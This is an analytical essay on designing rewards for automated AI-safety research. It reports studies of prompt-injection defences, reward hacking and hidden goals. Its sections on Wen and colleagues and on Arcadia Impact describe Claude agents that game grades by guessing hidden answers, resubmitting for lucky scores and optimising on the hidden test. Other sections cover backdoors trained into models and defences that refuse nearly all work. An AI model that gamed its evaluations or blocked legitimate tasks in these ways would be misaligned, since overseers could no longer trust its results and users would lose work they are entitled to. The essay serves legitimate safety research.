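Random audits would make this cheaper. The evaluator could pay most researchers on the basis of their own tests, run the full attack on a random tenth of submissions, and impose a penalty of *L* points in place of any pay when a claim turns out to be badly wrong. The careless researcher's average pay is then

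0.9 × 96 − 0.1 × *L*

This is less than the honest researcher's 60 if *L* is more than 264. An AI system in training can receive a negative reward of that size, though large, rare penalties make training noisier. The average cost falls from about $1,500 to $150 per submission. Nine out of ten defences would not have faced a strong attacker, so anyone who wanted to use one would have to pay for the full attack first.

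## When the attacker is too strong or the defence does too little

With a competent attacker, the combined rule gives the honest researcher a reward of 60 and the careless one 10. If the evaluator uses an attacker that always gets past every defence, both get zero. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system can accept such a pessimistic evaluation, because the error only makes the company more careful. But an AI researcher in training learns from the difference in reward between its better and worse work, and an overwhelming attacker removes that difference.

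### Eight zeros

Training that compares several attempts at one task learns nothing when they all score the same, which is also how a sandbagging model can avoid learning a skill. Suppose an AI system proposes eight defences. Each earns 1 if it holds and 0 if it breaks, and each has the same chance *p* of holding. Then

chance of a difference = 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Chance that each defence holds | Groups of eight that contain a difference |
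|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

An attacker that nearly always fails is as uninformative as one that nearly always succeeds. Uninformative tests also waste money. If a qualified attacker costs $400 per defence, testing a group of eight costs $3,200. When 1% of defences hold, only about one group in 13 contains a defence that holds, so each useful group costs about $41,000.

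The same thing happens in ordinary training. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave a small model eight tries at each of 37,970 maths problems. On 51.4% of the problems, the model got every try right or every try wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task.

Rewarding each defence for the share of attacks it stops, instead of all or nothing, makes ties rarer. But the method Koyluoglu studied also divides each score's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If one defence stops a single attack in 100 and the other seven stop none, it gets the same boost as if it had stopped all 100. When scores are close to zero, the model may be learning mostly from chance.

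### Partial credit and weaker attackers

Koyluoglu's remedy was to predict which problems would give mixed results and train on those. Training then improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points instead of 4.1, with no extra answers. Choosing problems doesn't help, however, if the model fails at all of them. An evaluator could likewise pick the attacker that currently breaks about half of a researcher's defences, but scores would no longer be comparable between researchers because everybody would score about 50%.

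Partial credit can help in that case. Payment by effort is one form of it, because a defence that takes 20 hours to break earns more than one that takes an hour. But the researcher may learn to collect the partial credit and stop there. *Agnostics* (2025) tried partial credit with a model learning to program. A program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2, and a correct one earned 1. The model began writing programs that ignored the problem and printed "0", and it ended up solving fewer problems than a comparison model. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues gave an equivalent warning about defences, which they do not count as more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

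Partial credit can also hold back a researcher that isn't cheating. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training can get stuck on mediocre answers for arbitrarily long if the model produces them more often than good ones. Giving the mediocre answers a low score can then speed up learning. Mediocre defences are presumably much easier to produce than good ones, so partial credit based on effort looks risky once some defences have begun to work.

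The other remedy is to use a series of increasingly strong attackers. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) did this for image classifiers, moving to a stronger attack when the classifier stopped improving and continuing to test it against the weaker ones. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports better results with milder attacks than with standard adversarial training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a small grid world planned for the worst possible interference and became so cautious that it avoided the path to its goal. It reached the goal when the researchers limited the interference so that the agent could still recover roughly 30% of the gap between the worst-case and the normal result.

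Easier tasks have to teach something that the hard task needs. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten points long. It never succeeded with any of four training methods, three of which had features meant to help when rewards are rare. It did succeed when graphs with five branches of five points were added to the training. Adding graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer.

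A researcher could learn the same kind of shortcut from weak attackers. In a hypothetical example, the reward is the average share of attacks stopped.

| Defence | Weak attacker | Medium attacker | Strong attacker | Plain average | Weighted 1 : 2 : 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 37% |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 46% |

X ranks first on a plain average, even though it scores zero against the strongest attacker. Giving stronger attackers more weight corrects the ranking here, and the weaker attackers' results still help compare defences when the strongest attacker breaks all of them. Whatever the weights, only the result against the strongest attacker can support a claim that a defence is safe.

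### Powers that no attacker has

A conservative assumption never makes a defence look better than it is, but it can lead evaluators to rank two defences in the wrong order. For example, an AI agent might read web pages on which outsiders can buy advertisements. The attack success rates below are invented.

| Defence | Attacker can buy an advertisement | Attacker can also rewrite the site owner's text |
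|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Ignore instructions in advertisements | 5% | 100% |
| Ignore every web page | 0% | 0% |

Against the more powerful attacker, a filter that stops nearly all realistic attacks earns no reward, the same as having no defence. Only stopping the agent from reading the web earns any reward.

A real example is AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It includes a website belonging to a harmless person called Dora, and the attacker's instruction is placed in Dora's own text. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this power "overly strong" because the agent cannot tell whether Dora or an intruder wrote the instruction. In their own benchmark, the attacker controls only the advertising banner.

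A test can also give the attacker an unusual power while leaving out an obvious one. Many researchers have defended road-sign classifiers against tiny changes to an image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. They conclude that robustness is not clearly related to security unless the researcher knows what real attackers can do.

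Training against unrealistic attacks sometimes protects against realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors on attacks that no criminal could carry out, then tested them on feasible ones. The training protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) well, but brought little or no benefit for text and malware. Unrealistic attacks are tempting because they are quick to generate. For malware, one took 0.002 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for a working example.

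Other researchers want to limit the attacker in tests because real attackers face limits. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises an attack on a healthcare detector that would need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector themselves. It argues that tests like this ignore the other layers of security and may hinder the development of practical defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) allows each attack it compares the same number of queries, partly because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may get an attacker caught.

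On the other hand, if the attacker is limited, the test can end up measuring that limit instead of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes the attacker has ample computing power so that the result reflects the strength of the defence, and Athalye and colleagues call it "not meaningful" to restrict that power artificially. Limits also go out of date as computing gets cheaper and people publish their attack tools.

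Both sides have a point, but about different powers of the attacker. A real attacker can acquire knowledge, computing power and practice with time and money, so a reward should still require tests that include them. A stranger cannot gain control over Dora's text by working harder, because that control depends on the attacker's position. The test should include it only if the attacker could plausibly hold that position, as an AI system that maintains the website would. The evaluator can test the risk of getting caught, rather than assume it, by including the monitor in the defence and letting the attacker continue until the monitor stops it.

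The evaluator should fix the list of the attacker's powers before anyone submits a defence. Otherwise a researcher can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Validity checks can then enforce the list, as they did for GPT-Red.

### Defences that do nothing

Even with realistic powers, the reward has a loophole, because an AI system that refuses every request never does anything harmful. The assumption that the attacker always tries makes this worse, since it leaves no ordinary use in which a defence could do damage. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison that puts ordinary use back in. One image defence made more mistakes than an undefended classifier on normal images and fewer on attacked ones. It was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In general,

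break-even share = mistakes added without attacks / (mistakes added without attacks + mistakes prevented under attack)

At 7.1%, the defence prevents about 13 mistakes under attack for each one it adds in normal use. If the evaluator sets the attackers' share at 100%, any benefit under attack outweighs even the total loss of normal use.

Refusal is also easy to learn. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a protective introduction to each prompt. They warn that a model rewarded only on harmful requests can settle on one all-purpose refusal, so they added maths problems that the protected model still had to solve. They chose problems it could reliably solve, so that the introduction would be the likely cause of any mistake. But then nearly every attempt scored the same and the training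 signal disappeared again, so they restored it with a small bonus for shorter correct answers.

Finished defences have the same fault. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested jailbreak defences on harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous. A defence called Self-Defend made a Gemma model refuse outright more than half of the requests in one set. A reward for defences therefore needs a *usefulness condition*, a requirement that the protected system can still do its job.

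### What AgentDyn measures

AgentDyn, published in February 2026, tests whether agents can still complete their tasks with defences in place. It combines 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life with attacks to make 560 test cases. A task takes about seven steps on average, and the agent has to revise its plan and follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence that ignores all outside instructions, or keeps the agent to its original plan, will fail. Such defences do well on AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks need that kind of replanning.

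Li and colleagues tested ten defences. These are the results for the nine that they ran with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
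| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A reward based on the last column would go to CaMeL, which completed no tasks. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it fails when the plan has to change. Its score may also depend on preparation, because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests for that reason. The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a specially trained model. It had the best balance of usefulness and security, completing 53.4% of tasks under attack and letting through 9.0% of attacks. Li and colleagues admit that their attacks are weak against the newest models. All the attacks used one generic message written in advance, so an adaptive attacker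 would probably do better.

An evaluator has to measure usefulness during attacks as well. PromptGuard2, for example, discards any document in which it detects an attack, so the agent loses the information it needed.

Which defences earn a reward also depends on the form of the condition. Suppose a defended agent must complete at least 80% as many tasks as the undefended agent, both with and without attacks. Of the nine defences in the table, only Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting qualify, and the better of them lets through more than a quarter of the attacks. Meta SecAlign would also qualify, and it lets through far fewer. If the reward instead multiplies the share of attacks stopped by the share of tasks completed under attack, DRIFT scores 0.27, below the undefended agent's 0.35. That ranking is probably wrong for an agent that can make bank payments. The evaluator has to decide how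 many lost tasks to accept for each prevented attack.

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has already used GPT-5 to search for defences under a condition like this. GPT-5 rewrote the program that surrounds an agent, with AgentDyn as the test. The search could build on a rewritten program only if that program kept at least 80% of the original's successes on every measure of usefulness. When the benchmark's attacks no longer revealed enough failures, a second search created new attacks and kept only those that succeeded while the agent still finished the user's task.

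With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the chosen program cut the attack success rate from 50.4% to 3.0% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 36.1% to 39.1%. Wang and colleagues measured what the new attacks contributed by comparing two searches with the same starting point and budget, one that used the new attacks and one that did not. Among programs at least as useful as the chosen one, the best from the search with the new attacks let through 17 of 560 attacks, and the best from the other search let through 146. The 3.0% is an optimistic estimate, because the search selected programs on the same benchmark cases used to measure it.

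Wang and colleagues also reran older defences. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reported that its prompt-injection monitor stopped every attack on AgentDyn, and that the agent completed 48.3% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. In the rerun with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor again stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 9.5% of tasks under attack.

### Repairs that keep the program working

Averages can hide a defence that is safe on some cases and useful on others but never both at once. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by requiring every piece of work to be both safe and useful. The benchmark gives an AI agent a real software project with planted security flaws and an hour to repair them. The agent is told what kind of attacker to expect, but not the number, type or location of the flaws.

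reward = exploit blocked (0 or 1) × program still works (0 or 1)

The 250 repair tasks cover 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. An agent that protects a file server by disabling downloads scores zero. The best of the eleven agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67% of tasks on a single try and 79% within four tries. The weakest repaired 42% on a single try.

Both checks can be too lenient, accepting a repair that blocks the known exploit but not its variants, or too strict, rejecting a sound repair because it differs from the expected one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of AI judges to examine repairs, then reviewed the disagreements by hand. They then added tests for incomplete repairs and replaced checks that had demanded a particular code structure. The exploits are still fixed in advance, so no attacker studies the finished repair.

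The results also show that a suitable average success rate doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four tries on 132 tasks and failed all four on 52. A method that compares the four tries at each task could therefore have learned only from the 66 of 250 tasks with mixed results. If the chance of success had been 67% on every task, about 196 would have given mixed results. An evaluator who adjusts an attacker until half of all defences hold should check that results also vary within each group of tries.

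## Shared blind spots, gamed grading and research without an attacker

Even a well-chosen attacker can miss important flaws if it tends to overlook the same things as the researcher. This is a risk in automated safety research, where the researcher, attacker and judge may all be copies of one model or closely related models. In *AgentSafeEvo*, for example, the attacker and defender both started as the same small model.

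### When two attackers miss the same flaw

Suppose two attackers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If their errors are identical, both miss 20% and the second attacker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

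chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both miss rates at 20%, this is 4% + 16% × ρ.

The same formula applies when one of the two is the researcher. A researcher fixes the flaws it notices, so only the flaws it missed are left for the attacker to find. The last column shows how many of those the attacker also misses.

| Correlation of errors | Both miss | Attacker's miss rate on flaws the researcher left |
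|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.26 | 8% | 41% |
| 0.36 | 10% | 49% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the attacker's misses and the defence builder's have a correlation of 0.36, an attacker that misses 20% of flaws overall misses about half of those the builder left in. A qualifying test on reference defences built by other people would not reveal this, because it measures the overall 20% rate.

The two middle correlations were measured, but in models judging statements rather than attacking. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. But pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9%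 with another. Accuracy mattered more. In the example above, halving both miss rates would cut the shared misses from 10% to about 4%, while lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut them only to 8%.

Adding more models of the same kind brings little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and calculated how many independent judges they were worth:

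effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges (*k* = 9) are worth only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. These shared errors matter most for attackers, because one success is enough to break a defence.

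*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

Models differ more when they search for weaknesses. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software on a real program and confirmed 265 security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% were each found by only one model. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, two leading models both succeeded on 91 targets, but one succeeded alone on another 56 and the other on 26.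 These results support using attackers from several developers more strongly than the studies of judging do.

A strong attacker can also miss effective techniques. In *AutoPI* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of prompt-injection scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one specific technique. Evaluators should therefore check which techniques the attacker tried as well as how often it succeeded.

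Some shared errors come from the instructions. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Attackers from different developers would likewise share any gap in the evaluator's list of permitted attacks. Redundancy still helped in the AI experiment, where a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

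The best response to shared blind spots is to choose attackers for skill first and then for variety, and to include people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the human contestants together outperformed the automated search. Human experts can share a blind spot too, as HAWK's reviewers did. The evaluator can measure the remaining overlap by using the AI researcher's past defences that somebody else later broke as reference defences, because the researcher is known to miss their flaws.

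### A wrong assessment without any scheming

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes what could happen when errors like these accumulate over a whole research programme. It assumes that no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

1. A developer wants an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that its next AI system is scheming. The estimate should be accurate as well as low.
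2. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the system a chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.
3. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that human reviewers don't notice.
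4. Even correct results can lead to a wrong assessment. They may share assumptions and methods, and the AI researchers share training data and sometimes weights. Anyone who treats the results as independent will be overconfident.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the developer may already have deployed a misaligned system.

The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a system is not scheming but all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If the shared theory makes the ten results together only as informative as one, the probability is still about 33%.

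According to the paper, errors will probably be harder to find in AI research than in human research. AI systems may produce more work than people can review, make mistakes that no person would make, and eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to graded attacks. When an attack makes an agent leak a password, a program can confirm the leak whether or not the attacker and the researcher share a theory. Correlated errors cause harm when the attack fails, because nobody can check directly whether a better attack exists. Automated red teaming also involves judgement about which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the result.

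The risk is greater when a developer combines many grades. Ten defences that have each survived the same family of attackers may look like ten independent pieces of evidence that a system is safe, but a single technique those attackers missed could defeat them all. A reward that ranks individual defences reasonably well can therefore still produce a collection that makes the system look safer than it is.

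### Nine agents and one score

An AI researcher can also earn an undeserved reward through the grading. The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues was on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. It imitates the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

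score = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would give 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes a study in which two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and scored 0.23 on a task about which chatbot reply people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results, and scored 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two subjects they had not used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. The researchers found no significant improvement in a trial with Claude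 Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems.

The agents also found several ways to cheat, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the code to see whether it worked.
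- Agents trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed single answers in a submission and watched the score to discover the correct ones.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

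### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three similar experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers also copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goal. The answers gave them some insight into the agent's behaviour but could be false.

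In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to exploit random variation in the score. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the hidden one.

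In another run, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. A fixed training procedure served as the attack and determined the score. The agents' first submissions got nearly full marks. With little left to gain, the agents built stronger attacks and used them to improve their methods, and they did so again when the researchers repeated the run. Arcadia Impact considers this its most successful run by far. The agents made the test harder without any reward for doing so, but this is weak evidence that others would do the same.

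In the last run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that the AI safety community had absorbed Claude's opinions, and AI judges scored it. One agent noticed that the same text had received scores of both 5.75 and 3.0. Soon all of the agents were resubmitting unchanged posts in the hope of a better score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a draft of their own, but the agents kept going back to resubmission. A rerun with a different Claude model ended the same way, and its agents settled on the same unusual piece of evidence. The researchers acknowledge that requiring a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the cheating.

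### Which cheats a strong attacker would catch

| Way of gaming the grade | Would a strong-attacker rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Beating a fixed attack | Yes, because a new attacker adapts to the submission |
| Using an accidental pattern in the test data | Yes, if the attacker can write new test cases |
| Resubmitting until the score is lucky | Only if the evaluator tests the winner again |
| Working out hidden answers from scores | No |
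| Getting correct answers by a forbidden method | No |
| Exploiting an inconsistent AI judge | No |

Only an attacker who knows the method can catch the accidental patterns. Wen and colleagues found that some of these patterns also worked on their harder test questions, so an ordinary test on unfamiliar data could miss them. An attacker who had read the method could write mathematics problems whose most common answer is wrong.

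Luck has a simpler remedy. The evaluator can score the chosen work again and pay only for the new score.

To prevent agents from stealing answers or using forbidden methods, the evaluator needs better control of the grading. The evaluator can hide individual scores, keep the answers where the agents can't access them and inspect how the method works. A separate agent could also rebuild the method from written instructions and submit that version for scoring. This would remove any advantage from a lucky training run or a list of stolen answers, and the instructions would be easier to inspect than hundreds of submissions. Anthropic recommends using evaluations that the agents can't tamper with and having humans inspect both the results and the methods. The inspector shouldn't rely on a rising score or a general impression, since both were misleading in Arcadia Impact's run on linked concepts.

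### Sorting research by whether it can be attacked

A strong attacker is useful only if there is something to attack. Safety research falls roughly into three groups.

| Kind of research | Examples | How a reward could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences with a checkable break | Jailbreak filters, prompt-injection defences, repairs to software | Attack the finished defence |
| Claims an adversary could test with some work | Methods for detecting hidden goals or sandbagging, claims that a training method works on new data | Build a case on which the claim should fail |
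| Work judged by argument | Threat models, theories of how AI systems generalise, overall safety assessments | Check the reasoning, with tests of any predictions it makes |

The boundaries between the rows can move. For example, a theory of why AI systems scheme belongs in the last row, but if it predicts how a particular model will behave, somebody can test the prediction.

### Testing a method for detecting hidden goals

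There is no obvious way to show that a detection method fails, because nobody knows for certain which hidden goals an ordinary model has. Researchers can get around this by training hidden goals into models themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country or flattering users. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. Then, acting as the adversary, they collected prompts that made the models confess and trained the models not to. They did this in two ways, one of which made the models better at concealing their behaviour.

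An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With only ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which uses a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the same tool reached 86.6%. On models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse.

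A reward based on the easy models would therefore have gone to tools that bring almost no benefit on the hard ones. The evaluator can apply the strong-attacker rule by letting a red team read the detection method and train a model to evade it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confession in general, but not to evade each specific tool, so a fully adaptive test would be harsher. Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training that installs them tends to leave clear traces in the model.

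### Work judged by argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions. A red team can look for objections to a theory, but no program can confirm that an objection succeeds, so rewarding objections may reward persuasive writing.

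One approach is to grade smaller steps. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) proposes rating arguments instead of conclusions, on the grounds that people can often agree that an objection is sound without agreeing on the theory it attacks. It also presents each argument alongside existing arguments on the subject, to make the new argument easier to evaluate.

The evidence on using AI judges to rate research is mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas and found only weak agreement. The judges also rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, which the expert ratings did not support. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two AI judges often agreed with each other on qualities where they disagreed with experts, possibly because both rated polished writing more highly. *The Alien Space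 of Science* (2026) is more encouraging. In a test on only ten pairs of research reports, its AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time.

Planted flaws can help here too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests having a red team hide errors in a set of research papers and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests testing AI researchers on projects whose results are known but too recent to appear in their training data. Either test could show whether a judge is good enough to set rewards, though neither covers mistakes that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

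Carlsmith also hopes that automated empirical research will help test and improve conceptual research. A larger reward for theories that make risky predictions and turn out to be right could encourage this.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely try

Some predictions are too dangerous to test directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Someone training an AI system to make money can start with a virtual trading account, then move to a real one and accept some losses. This approach doesn't work for finding out whether a superintelligent system is aligned, because releasing it could cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct the training.

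A stronger attacker doesn't remove this limit, because a control evaluation is itself a safe substitute for the real event. Researchers can run similar tests on weaker models, plant dangerous goals in them and check whether the results still hold as the models improve. How much this reveals about a superhuman system depends on whether capabilities grow smoothly and whether lessons from today's models carry over. The note treats both questions as open disagreements. A reward can pay for results on weaker models, but anyone who applies those results to a much stronger model needs a separate argument that they still hold.
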